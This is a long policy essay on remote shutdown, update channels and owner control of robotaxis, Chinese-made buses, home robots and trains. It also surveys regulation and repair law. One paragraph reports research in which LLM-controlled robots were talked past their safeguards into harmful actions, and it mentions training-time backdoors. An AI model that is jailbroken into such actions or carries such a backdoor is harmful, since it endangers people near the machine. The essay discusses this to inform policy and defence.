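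Officials with their own switch could stop a fleet even if the company refused to obey. California's rules don't create such a switch, and the override they regulate works on only one car. A fleet-wide switch would still depend on the maker, which would probably have to build it into the cars' software, and a later update could break or remove it. It would not have helped in Wuhan, where the cars had already stopped and the passengers needed them to move. Whether governments should have such a switch depends on what would prevent them from abusing it.

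Stopping a single car can be easy. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

### Why stopping every car can be dangerous

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Whether a stop is safe depends on where it happens. California requires manufacturers to explain how a failing car will move clear of the traffic lanes, as far as practicable, before it stops. A command to halt immediately would prevent the car from moving out of the lanes first.

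Cars are also likely to stop in bad places. In 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority reported to the utilities commission that unplanned robotaxi stops had lasted from minutes to hours. They were concentrated downtown, at intersections and on streets with buses or cycle routes. Many were on the 12% of streets that account for more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes. The public reported these stops, so the data over-represent busy streets, where someone is more likely to be there to report them. But a stopped car also does the most harm on those streets.

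A fleet-wide stop can also overwhelm the crews who have to clear the cars. If 1,000 cars halted and each needed a crew for 20 minutes, a company with 50 crews would take nearly seven hours to clear them, and longer if the stopped cars blocked the crews' way. During a wildfire or an earthquake, those cars could be stopped on the roads that people need to escape.

A gradual withdrawal avoids most of this. The company stops accepting new rides, lets each car finish its trip, and sends it to a depot. The freeway order worked roughly this way, since Waymo could keep its cars off freeways without halting any of them. An immediate stop makes sense if the cars themselves are the danger, for example because a hacker is steering them or a new update has disabled their brakes at low speed. Even then, stopping only the affected cars would be safer, if the company can identify them.

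The DMV used to learn about stranded driverless cars mainly from social media and the news. Companies must now report each car that needs a person to retrieve or drive it. They must say how long it was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether others from the same fleet stopped at the same time. Reports of several cars stopping together could give an early warning of a failure like Wuhan's.

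### Do California's rules conflict with federal law?

American states license drivers and direct traffic, while the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles. A driverless car blurs that division because its software is both the driver and part of the vehicle. Inside Global Tech, a blog run by the law firm Covington & Burling, argues that some of California's requirements may intrude on NHTSA's authority. Its two examples are the voice device for emergency officials and a light or display that shows when the self-driving system is on.

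If a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, the federal Safety Act bars states from setting a different standard for it. No federal standard deals specifically with how a driverless car communicates with police, so the objection is weaker for now. But federal law can also override a state law that obstructs a federal purpose. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that Honda should have fitted an air bag, because federal regulators had deliberately given makers a choice of restraints. A company could argue that NHTSA wants similar freedom for driverless cars, but it would need evidence that the agency had decided this.

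The objection is also practical, because a company could not easily send the same car from San Francisco to Phoenix if every state required different equipment.

A geofencing directive looks much more like ordinary traffic control. A police officer can already order a human driver off a street, and the directive is the same kind of order to the company that does the driving. The freeway restriction likewise limits where Waymo may operate without regulating the car's design. If NHTSA adopted a national standard for emergency communication, California might have to give up its own design for the voice device, but it would have a good argument for keeping its power to order the cars out of an area.

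## Can a supplier, a foreign state or an intruder take over the update channel?

California's rules are based on the assumption that a robotaxi company controls its own cars. But a supplier that runs part of the update system, a foreign government that gives the maker orders, or an intruder who breaks in might be able to use the same connection. There is good evidence that makers have this kind of access and that outsiders have broken into robots on sale to the public. No foreign government is known to have used a maker's connection to stop a fleet.

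### The Oslo bus test

Ruter runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, and its fleet includes more than 100 buses from the Chinese maker Yutong. In 2025 it tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL to find out what remote access each one allowed. The tests took place inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach the buses. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* sets out the results, which the company released in late October.

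The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, so anyone changing its software had to plug into it, according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*.

Yutong, by contrast, could update software and run diagnostics on each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The connection also gave it access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or leave it unable to run. Ruter also said that nobody could drive the bus remotely and that the cameras had no internet connection. ScandAsia reports that Ruter stressed there was no evidence that anyone had misused the access.

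Some headlines claimed more than Ruter did. Ruter described a route to the bus's power system, but no trial of using it to stop the bus.

The experts also found security flaws, since fixed by the provider, in a Chinese software update platform whose clients include Yutong. An intruder who got into a shared platform might be able to reach several makers' vehicles without help from any of the makers.

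The test covered only one bus from each maker, so it can't separate the effect of a bus's origin from the effect of its age. Newer European buses can also be updated remotely. Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports* gives the Mercedes eIntouro as an example.

Ruter can isolate the Yutong bus's critical functions because only one link connects them to the outside. Ruter is developing firewalls to keep control local, and is delaying incoming signals so that its staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus. Compiled code is hard to read, so the delay may be most useful for holding back an unexpected update, but it will also hold up genuine security fixes. Removing the SIM card would prevent the bus from being disabled remotely, but Sustainable Bus reports that the bus would also lose other connected services.

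Ruter is also writing stricter security requirements into future purchases. It expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate, so a buyer may soon have to settle these questions before signing a contract.

### Yutong's reply and the inquiries abroad

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. It also says the update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

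Ruter and Yutong disagree about the power supply; Ruter never suggested that Yutong could steer a bus. A bus that gets no power from its battery can't move, however well the maker has separated the brakes from the modem. Ruter's finding deserves more weight because Ruter's experts examined the bus and Yutong has sales to protect. But a supervised attempt to stop a bus remotely would be better evidence than either company's statement. Yutong's promise to ask for approval is a weaker assurance than a technical barrier, since the company could break its promise, by choice or under pressure.

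Denmark's inquiry concerned a larger fleet, the transport authority Movia's 469 Chinese buses, 262 of them from Yutong. The Danish civil protection agency had recorded no remote shutdowns, but it warned that attackers could exploit the buses' internet connections, cameras, microphones and satellite positioning. Movia was reassured by a conference presentation by Norwegian advisers. It told the Associated Press that, according to the advisers, neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus (*Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback*, 2025). That is compatible with Ruter's finding if "control" means driving. Denmark does not appear to have published a final conclusion.

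Britain began its investigation on 10 November 2025. RSIS reports that it ended on 3 January 2026 with much the same finding as Ruter's, that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible but there was no evidence that anyone had done it. British operators could keep buying and using the buses.

In May 2026 the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave Parliament's transport committee a more reassuring account. According to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), England has just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of all its buses and 12% of its electric ones. The Vehicle Certification Agency had assessed Yutong's update process and found that it met the government's security expectations. Mechanics install the updates in a workshop, not remotely.

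The two British accounts can both be true if the buses still have a remote connection for diagnostics. The workshop rule would then control new software but not necessarily stop somebody from sending a command.

Singapore's 20 Yutong buses have no over-the-air capability, and authorised staff update them on site by cable. Yutong has supplied other buses with a remote update channel, which suggests that buyers can have some say in whether their buses include one.

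### What the United States bans in cars

The US government has acted against suppliers rather than the connection itself. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security finalised a rule on passenger vehicles with ties to China or Russia (*Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains*, 2025). The rule covers the system that lets a car communicate with the outside world by mobile network, satellite, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and the system that lets it drive itself.

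| What the rule prohibits | Starting with |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Sale of new connected cars by makers with such ties, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware from companies with such ties | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year |

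The rule also bars makers with such ties from running robotaxi services, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. It does not cover cars already on the road.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) argues that China and Russia can legally compel carmakers and their suppliers to cooperate with security and intelligence services. A supplier with privileged access to a car could then have to hand over the car's data or let officials manipulate it remotely. This argument applies even to honest suppliers, because they also have to obey the law at home.

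The bureau first considered covering six systems, including driver assistance and battery management, but dropped those two after carmakers and others asked for a narrower rule. Ruter was worried about remote access to the battery. The American rule addresses that danger only indirectly, by controlling the equipment and software that a remote command would have to pass through.

The rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The bureau left out buses and heavier trucks because it found their supply chain too complex to include, but it called the threat from them acute and said it intended to write a separate rule for them.

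The rule affects updates most directly in how it treats old code. According to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), software parts from before 17 March 2026 are exempt, but only if no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them after that date. A carmaker can therefore keep a Chinese supplier's old code in its cars as long as a company outside such control takes over the updates.

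A company can apply for permission to do what the rule prohibits. The application has to describe the software, assess the threat and propose safeguards. The Commerce Department granted Volvo Cars permission in May 2026 and refused Polestar in June, although the Chinese group Geely owns a majority of both, according to Reuters' *EV maker Polestar's quarterly sales volumes slide amid US market ban*. Polestar therefore has to stop selling new cars in the United States from model year 2027. Electrek's *Polestar barred from US over the Chinese connected vehicle rule* calls the refusal "a dangerous precedent" and points out that workers in South Carolina assemble one Polestar model. Ownership can't explain why the decisions differed. If the department relied on differences in the two companies' technical safeguards, publishing its reasons would help other carmakers meet the same standard.

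Congress may replace this case-by-case approach with the much stricter Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would write the ban into law and extend it. Under the version that a Senate committee approved in July, the government could bar a carmaker if Chinese entities together owned more than 15% of it (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, warned that the bill needed narrowing, and critics feared that it would cover European carmakers. Mercedes-Benz is an obvious candidate because two Chinese investors have each held just under 10% of it for years.

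Negotiators from both chambers of Congress announced a deal in early December 2026. According to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, the House was due to vote in the week of 7 December on a ban on Chinese cars lasting at least 15 years. The ban needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

### The American listing of foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 28 July 2026 it extended the list to advanced robots made abroad. The FCC can't authorise anything on the list, and most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the agencies' fear that malign actors could use data from the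 robots to "remotely commandeer" them.

According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a covered robot moves around, works at a distance from its human operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It also has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or remote command. Humanoids and four-legged robots fit this description, as do many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. The definition excludes connected vehicles, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

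The listing applies only to new models. Shops can still sell models the FCC authorised earlier, owners can keep using their robots, and the rule does not restrict what federal agencies buy. A maker can ask the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to exempt a device or a class of devices. A robot is also exempt if its maker builds it in the United States with at least 65% American components by cost. That share rises in 2029, to 75% according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* and to 70% according to K&L Gates. The test comes from a federal purchasing standard, which matches the 75% figure.

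By default, the FCC's rules bar software changes to any device on the list, even one the FCC authorised years ago. Security holes in robots already in use could not have been patched. The FCC's *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) therefore allows updates that protect consumers or keep the robots working, until at least 1 January 2029.

The waiver was sensible, but it shows how little the listing does about robots already in the country. A Chinese maker keeps its update channel to every robot it has sold there and can sell more of the same models, including the Unitree G1, a humanoid that many American laboratories use.

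### What intruders have done to robots

The case for the listing relies partly on real security failures, and K&L Gates summarises three that the government cited. Early in 2026, a flaw in a household robot gave outsiders access to thousands of machines, reportedly as many as 7,000, and to their live video, sound and maps of people's homes. In September 2025, researchers published a way to take over robots made by the Chinese company Unitree and use each one to look for others nearby. In April 2025, a report described a possible preinstalled back door in some four-legged robots that gave remote access to the camera and full control of the machine.

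Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* says the September flaw affected four Unitree models, two of them humanoids, and could spread from robot to robot. Robots of the type in the April report had been running on networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo.

Unitree acknowledged security problems in late September 2025 and said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon. Those fixes have to come through the company's own update channel, so an American owner who distrusts Unitree still depends on it to keep other intruders out.

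An intruder may not need to steal a signing key or break into the software if an AI model interprets a robot's instructions. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on such robots, describes experiments in which researchers talked them into harmful actions that their safeguards should have prevented. The machines included a Unitree robot and a wheeled robot from Clearpath, a Canadian company. The survey also covers models that somebody has tampered with during training so that they misbehave later. A maker that unknowingly installed such a model would sign and distribute it itself, and every robot would accept it as genuine.

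These findings are good evidence that commercial robots have had serious security holes, but much weaker evidence of a foreign government's intentions, because a careless mistake leaves a robot open to criminals and spies from anywhere. Even the suspected back door could have been a maintenance tool that somebody left switched on.

### Does it matter who made the machine?

Movia objected to the alarm over Yutong, saying that the problem affects every vehicle with this kind of electronics. American cars have been vulnerable too. In 2015 two researchers remotely made a Jeep lose power on an American highway, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A barrier between the car's internet connection and its controls might have prevented the attack, but a rule about Chinese suppliers would not have.

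The sponsors of the vehicle bill have also given critics reason to call it protectionist. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar begins with American manufacturing and "predatory trade practices" before calling Chinese cars a national security threat because of the data they collect. Senator Bernie Moreno speaks of "automotive fentanyl" that destroys working-class jobs. Some supporters of the robot listing are equally open about its economic purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026) calls the listing mainly a security measure but also welcomes it as industrial policy, because it gives American companies a protected market in which to build a rival to Unitree.

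A trade motive doesn't make the security argument wrong. The maker's home country matters as well as the design, because a government with power over the maker can order it to change a machine that has already passed inspection. Ruter's firewall protects against such an order only as long as it blocks the right signals, and few households could run anything like it for a robot vacuum cleaner.

The robot listing fits this reasoning less well than the car rule, because it depends on where a factory is and not on who controls the company. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that it may cover an American company that manufactures abroad and miss a foreign-owned one that manufactures in America. A factory's location is weak evidence of who holds the signing key. A Chinese-owned maker could assemble robots in Ohio from mostly American parts, keep its update servers in Shenzhen and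 stay off the list. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that observers widely understand the listing to be aimed at China, despite its neutral wording. A rule about who can sign updates and send commands would address remote control more directly.

### When the supplier is American

The United States government has also treated a domestic company's influence over its own product as a security risk. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October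 the company asked for a rehearing.

According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

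The argument applies at least as well to robots, since an American maker has the same power over its machines as a Chinese maker has over its own. Suppose a company sold supply-carrying robots to the army with a behaviour policy that barred them from carrying weapons. The army could argue, as the Pentagon did about Claude, that it can't depend on equipment whose supplier might restrict it during a war.

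But the ruling concerns a military supplier. It gives officials no access to anyone's update channel and no say over robots sold to warehouses or families. Anthropic had also openly asked for limits on how its customer used the product. A court might see less risk in a robot maker with the same technical power that had never tried to impose conditions, although the government's argument about ability would cover that company too.

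A military buyer worried about such a takeover could insist on robots that accept updates only from its own staff, much as Singapore has local staff update its buses by cable. The maker could then no longer stop or restrict the robots remotely, or enforce any limits it had placed on their use.

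## What can owners and operators refuse, and what happens if the maker fails?

A military buyer can insist on robots that only its own staff update, but someone who buys a car or a robot vacuum cleaner has to accept the maker's standard terms. Under these terms, the owner can usually refuse an update only by postponing it or taking the machine offline. Both options have drawbacks, and neither helps much if the maker goes out of business.

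### What the buyer gets

The buyer owns the hardware and has the right to keep, sell or scrap it. The buyer usually gets only a licence for the software, which is permission to run it on certain conditions. The maker also provides services from its own servers, such as a phone app and updates, which the contract often lets the maker end.

eufy's *End User License Agreement*, from a brand of home robots and other devices, lets the owner of a robot vacuum run one copy of the software for personal use but not modify it. The licence lasts as long as the buyer owns the robot, unless the buyer breaks a term and eufy ends it. The owner must then stop using the software, and a robot vacuum is of little use without it. A buyer who rejects the terms at the outset can return the robot for a refund.

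Tesla's *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*, its standard contract for American buyers, transfers title to the car and includes eight years of basic connectivity. After the warranty expires, Tesla may stop sending updates or leave existing functions out of them. Under the *Premium Package Agreement*, free charging and premium connectivity end when the car changes owners. Another form, for customers who move Full Self-Driving from an old Tesla to a new one, lets Tesla remove it from the new car if the company decides in good faith that the customer broke the terms.

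The order agreement also lets Tesla "locate and disable the Vehicle electronically" if the buyer defaults, for example by giving false information in the order. Tesla must first give any notice the law requires. The clause is a remedy for default, so it gives Tesla no general right to switch off a car that a customer has paid for. A buyer who thought Tesla had misused it would usually have to go to an arbitrator or a small claims court alone, because the contract rules out class actions for anyone who doesn't opt out of arbitration within 30 days of signing.

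Buyers of humanoid robots may know even less when they pay a deposit. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) for its home robot NEO forbid resale and leave the full terms of sale until purchase. Customers can still cancel for a full refund up to 14 days after 1X invites them to buy. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying that buyers accept a "social contract" in which 1X gets their data to improve the robot.

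### Refusing, reversing and disconnecting

A Tesla downloads new software by itself and the owner chooses when to install it, according to *Software Updates*, a chapter of the Model S manual. An owner who postpones an update will keep seeing the prompt, and some features may stop working. The warranty doesn't cover harm that results from failing to install an update. Tesla may also install new software while the car is in for service. Ruffo's *Tesla Is Forcing Updates* reproduces a notice in which Tesla told owners to install a certain version by 1 May 2020 to keep their connected features.

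According to the manual, owners cannot return to an earlier software version after installing an update. This matters when an update takes something away. In 2019 Tesla sent software that lowered the maximum battery voltage of 1,743 Model S cars, and owners sued over the lost range. Tesla settled in 2021 for $1.5 million, which included $625 for each owner plus legal fees and costs. Blocking old software helps keep attackers out, but it also prevents owners from going back to a version they preferred.

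Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, an owner can ask the company to deactivate the car's connection, but depends on Tesla to do it. The car then loses over-the-air updates, remote services and the phone app, and Tesla warns of possible "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability". Safety repairs would presumably require a workshop visit.

A eufy owner has less choice about updates but can disconnect more easily. A connected robot may install updates without notice or further consent, and these can erase data or reset settings. The owner can prevent this by keeping the robot off the internet. eufy's terms of July 2026, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), say users can't opt out of mandatory updates in "critical situations". Neato's *End-User License Agreement*, which covers another brand of robot vacuum, tells anyone who objects to automatic updates not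 to use the software.

| | Tesla car | eufy robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Installing updates | Owner chooses when | Automatic if the robot is online |
| Returning to an earlier version | Not possible | eufy may remove an update "in certain circumstances" |
| Disconnecting | Ask Tesla to do it | Keep the robot offline |
| What the owner loses offline | Over-the-air updates, app, remote services, perhaps other functions | Updates, online functions and possibly support |
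| Maker's commitment | Eight years of basic connectivity; updates may end after the warranty | No duty to maintain or support the software |

eufy also caps its liability, where the law allows, at what the owner paid for the product in the previous 12 months. For a robot bought two years ago, that could be nothing.

### Three disputed shutdowns

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some ended up in Chechnya. A Ukrainian businessman told CNN the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. His account is credible, since the machines had satellite tracking and remote-access equipment, but it doesn't establish whether Deere or the dealer sent the command. He also said the thieves were looking for ways around the lock. Even if they failed, they could sell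 the harvesters for parts.

Few people would object to locking stolen harvesters, but the case worries farmers because the same command could presumably stop a machine whose owner was in a dispute with Deere.

Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, claimed in September 2024 that Musk had remotely disabled a Tesla Cybertruck that Kadyrov had fitted with a machine gun and sent to the war in Ukraine. He gave no technical evidence, and Tesla doesn't appear to have confirmed it. The truck could have broken down for many other reasons. Kadyrov had earlier claimed that the truck was a gift from Musk, which Musk denied.

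The most detailed technical evidence comes from Poland and concerns locks built into the software, which need no remote command. In 2022 several trains made by the Polish company Newag wouldn't start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them for the regional railway of Lower Silesia. SPS, which had competed against Newag and won the work, hired three engineers associated with the security group Dragon Sector. They copied the software from the trains' control computers and worked out what it did.

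The engineers published their findings in December 2023. Some versions of the code disabled a train if it stood for at least ten days at certain workshops, including those of Newag's competitors. The code identified the workshops by their satellite coordinates. Other versions locked the train after somebody replaced a component, and some reported a fault after a set date. The engineers also found that an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab released a lock.

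A lock that stops a train from working because it has been at a rival's workshop has no obvious safety purpose, but the code alone doesn't prove who wrote it. Newag denied adding any such locks, called the accusations slander and suggested that someone else had tampered with the software. The engineers answered that they had found locks on trains belonging to several operators, which makes tampering by SPS less likely.

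Newag sued SPS and the engineers, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition, and a Warsaw court began hearing one of the cases in August 2024. Polish prosecutors also opened an investigation. No court appears to have issued a final ruling on who installed the locks.

### When the maker goes out of business

A maker owns its source code and signing keys but often rents its servers. If it goes bankrupt, the people managing its assets can sell the code and keys to pay creditors, but someone still has to pay for the servers. A buyer may want the company's patents or stock but not want to run an update service for existing customers. If nobody takes over the signing key, machines that check signatures can't accept new software unless someone finds a way around the check.

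Fisker, an American electric car company, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024 after making about 11,000 of its Ocean cars. American Lease, a New York company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, agreed to buy more than 3,200 unsold Oceans for up to $46.25 million. In October, after American Lease had paid most of the money, Fisker told it that the cars couldn't be moved to a server outside Fisker's control. American Lease objected in the bankruptcy court, arguing that the cars would be of little use to it unless they could connect to such a server.

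The two sides settled, and American Lease agreed to pay up to another $2.5 million for access to the software and cloud services over five years, or up to about $150 per car per year across the whole fleet. American Lease could get these terms because Fisker's creditors needed the sale to go through. Private owners had already paid for their cars and had no such leverage. They formed an owners' association, which looked for parts and tried to keep the software working.

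The Californian company Embodied made Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie relied on a language model that ran on remote servers, so it would stop talking when Embodied stopped paying for them. Embodied then sent a final update that let a Moxie connect to a server run by its owner, and volunteers could work on open-source software for that server. Owners needed some technical skill and their own account with a language model provider. Robots also had to receive the update before Embodied's servers shut down, so an owner who had kept Moxie offline could have missed it.

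People who owned Neato robots lost more, although Neato had a wealthy parent, the German company Vorwerk. Vorwerk closed Neato in 2023 and promised to keep its cloud service running for at least five years, but ended it in late 2025. 9to5Mac described the remaining robots as "dumb products", though they could still vacuum at the press of a button.

iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and in January 2026 its Chinese manufacturer and lender, Picea, became its sole owner. Fortune (2025) relayed the view that even in the worst case a Roomba should still clean, without its app or cloud connection. The service continued, but control of it moved to another country. iRobot's *Terms & Conditions*, a 2016 version that the company may have replaced since, allowed it to transfer its contracts to anyone without the owners' consent.

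To reassure customers, iRobot (2026) set up an American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, which has an independent board of US citizens and is responsible for protecting American customers' data. iRobot did not say in its announcement who would hold the signing keys or approve software updates. Picea might still be able to change what the robots do, even without access to customers' floor plans.

Support can also end while the maker is still in business. Roborock's *Software Security Support Policy* lists several robot vacuums whose security updates end two years after launch. Someone who buys one of these models a year after launch gets only one year of security updates.

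### What repair and data law adds

American copyright law bans breaking the digital locks on software, but the government grants exemptions every three years. The current ones, from October 2024, let owners of vehicles, tractors and many consumer devices bypass locks for diagnosis and repair. Vehicle owners may also bypass them to get operational data. The exemptions don't permit anyone to sell tools for bypassing the locks, and most owners lack the skill to do it without them.

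Some state laws go further. California requires manufacturers of most home electronics and appliances priced at $100 or more to supply parts, tools and documentation for seven years after they stop making a model. Since 2024, Colorado has required farm equipment makers to share repair tools and software. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, sued Deere in January 2025 for allegedly restricting farmers' access to such tools. None of these measures requires a maker to keep a cloud service running.

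Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that requires makers to give owners and independent garages access to the mechanical data that cars transmit wirelessly. Carmakers sued, a federal judge rejected their challenge in February 2025, and they appealed. The REPAIR Act, a bill in Congress that would create a similar national right, doesn't appear to have become law.

The European Union gives owners a broader right to data. Since September 2025, its Data Act has let users of connected products, including cars and robots, obtain the data their use generates and share it with others, such as repairers. Roborock tells its European customers how to request this data. Products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must also meet design rules that make the data easier to access. But the Act doesn't give anyone a right to install software or send commands.

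The EU's repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers of listed products to offer repairs at a reasonable price and bars software locks that obstruct repair without a legitimate reason. The list doesn't include cars, and although it includes vacuum cleaners, the design regulation it relies on to define them excludes robot vacuums. Separate sales law requires sellers to ensure that buyers of connected goods receive the updates needed to keep the goods working and secure for as long as a consumer could reasonably expect. This helps buyers if a healthy company stops supporting a product early, but doesn't help them much if the company goes bankrupt.

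European copyright law also gives some help to an operator in Lower Silesia's position. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn the machine code back into a form people can read) to correct errors. That right may not cover everything the engineers did to Newag's trains, but it weakens the argument that inspecting the code always infringes copyright.

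### The security objection

Carmakers argue that every extra route into a car is another that an attacker can use. NHTSA at first took their side, telling makers in June 2023 that Massachusetts's law conflicted with federal safety law because open remote access could let someone command steering, acceleration or brakes on many cars at once. Two months later it accepted that makers could comply safely by giving access through a short-range wireless link such as Bluetooth, which would require a repairer to be near the car.

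That compromise addresses much of the objection. A garage that reads fault codes in its own workshop doesn't need to reach a million cars over the internet. Access could also be limited to reading data, with separate permission for commands that test a part. In a 2021 report, the Federal Trade Commission found "scant evidence" for most of the manufacturers' arguments against repair.

The danger is greater if outsiders can install new code, since a flawed change to the brakes endangers people who never agreed to it. A repairer could still install software that the maker has already signed, without having the signing key. The problem is harder if the maker no longer exists and only new code can fix a security hole. Someone else would then need the power to sign the fix, and could also use it to sign harmful code.

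Makers sometimes defend restrictions on security grounds when the restrictions mostly protect their repair business. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Fiat Chrysler's Italian company, which required independent repairers to register and connect to its servers to use some diagnostic functions. The company cited cybersecurity, but the court held that it couldn't add conditions that EU vehicle law didn't contain.

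### Operators can bargain before they buy

A transport authority ordering 100 buses can negotiate terms that a household couldn't. It can require the maker to seek consent before each update, let local staff test it first, and supply a version that works without the maker's servers. It can also ask for escrow, in which a third party keeps the source code and releases it if the maker fails. To use that code, the operator would also need the signing keys, or a way to make the buses accept new ones, and people able to maintain the software. Ruter had to work out how to hold back Yutong's signals after its buses were already on the road.

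Business customers don't necessarily get better terms than consumers. Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service*, for industrial robot software, require customers' equipment to contact the company's servers at least once a month. If it doesn't, Intrinsic may suspend access and the software may stop working. A factory on these terms has less freedom to stay offline than the owner of a robot vacuum. Bear Robotics' *Customer Agreement Terms & Conditions*, for service robots, allow use only during the subscription and at an authorised site. Using the robot counts as accepting Bear Robotics' *End User License Agreement* (2026).

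Buyers also have less bargaining power after the sale. Lower Silesia's railway was a large customer of Newag, but when its trains wouldn't start, the contractor had to hire people to reverse-engineer the software. Before the sale, a buyer can ask for full documentation of every condition that disables the machine and for the right to have outsiders inspect the code, both of which would have helped Newag's customers.

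## Which rules cover humanoid and service robots?

Someone who can't negotiate good terms with a robot's maker has to rely on public law, and much of the law described so far applies only to road vehicles. Different authorities may regulate a humanoid that folds laundry in a house and one that stacks boxes in a warehouse, even if both are the same model and run the same software. In most places, neither needs a permit to operate.

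### Two American agencies and no licence

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers products sold for use in places such as homes and schools. It doesn't approve robots before sale or updates afterwards. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, though it can usually spend up to ten working days investigating first. After a hearing, the commission can order the company to stop selling the product, warn owners, and repair, replace or refund it. If the danger is imminent, the commission can ask a federal court to act sooner.

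The commission doesn't appear to have recalled a humanoid yet, but it has handled software faults in other machines. In 2006 Segway recalled about 23,500 self-balancing scooters because their wheels could suddenly reverse, and dealers fixed them by installing new software.

The commission has less power over a company that resists. In April 2021 it warned families to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after a child died. Peloton called the warning misleading and did not agree to a recall until May. It then sent an update that made the treadmill require a passcode, and at first owners without a paid subscription couldn't use the machine. Peloton gave them temporary free memberships while it worked on a fix. A home robot's maker could also cite safety as a reason to take away something owners had paid for, and the commission would have no chance to review the update first.

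The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers workplaces but has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. It can order an employer to remove a hazard and can impose a fine. The maximum fine in 2025 was $165,514 for a wilful or repeated violation. OSHA needs a court order to shut down a dangerous operation immediately against the employer's wishes. Some states run their own agencies with stronger powers. In California, an inspector who finds that a machine is an imminent hazard can forbid its use by attaching a notice to it.

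OSHA's orders go to the employer, who may not control the robot's software. If an update made a warehouse's humanoids walk too close to people, the employer would have to protect its staff, probably by switching the robots off, but only the maker could fix the code. OSHA generally has no power over a maker with no employees at the site, and the CPSC has none over a robot built and sold only for industry. So there may be no federal agency that can order the maker of a warehouse robot to recall it.

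The US also has no federal licence for operating a fleet of robots. Some states and cities regulate delivery robots on pavements, and San Francisco has required permits for them since 2017. But a company can put thousands of humanoids into American homes and warehouses without holding any permit that officials could restrict, the way California restricted Waymo's when it took the company's driverless cars off the freeways.

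### San Mateo County's plan for permits

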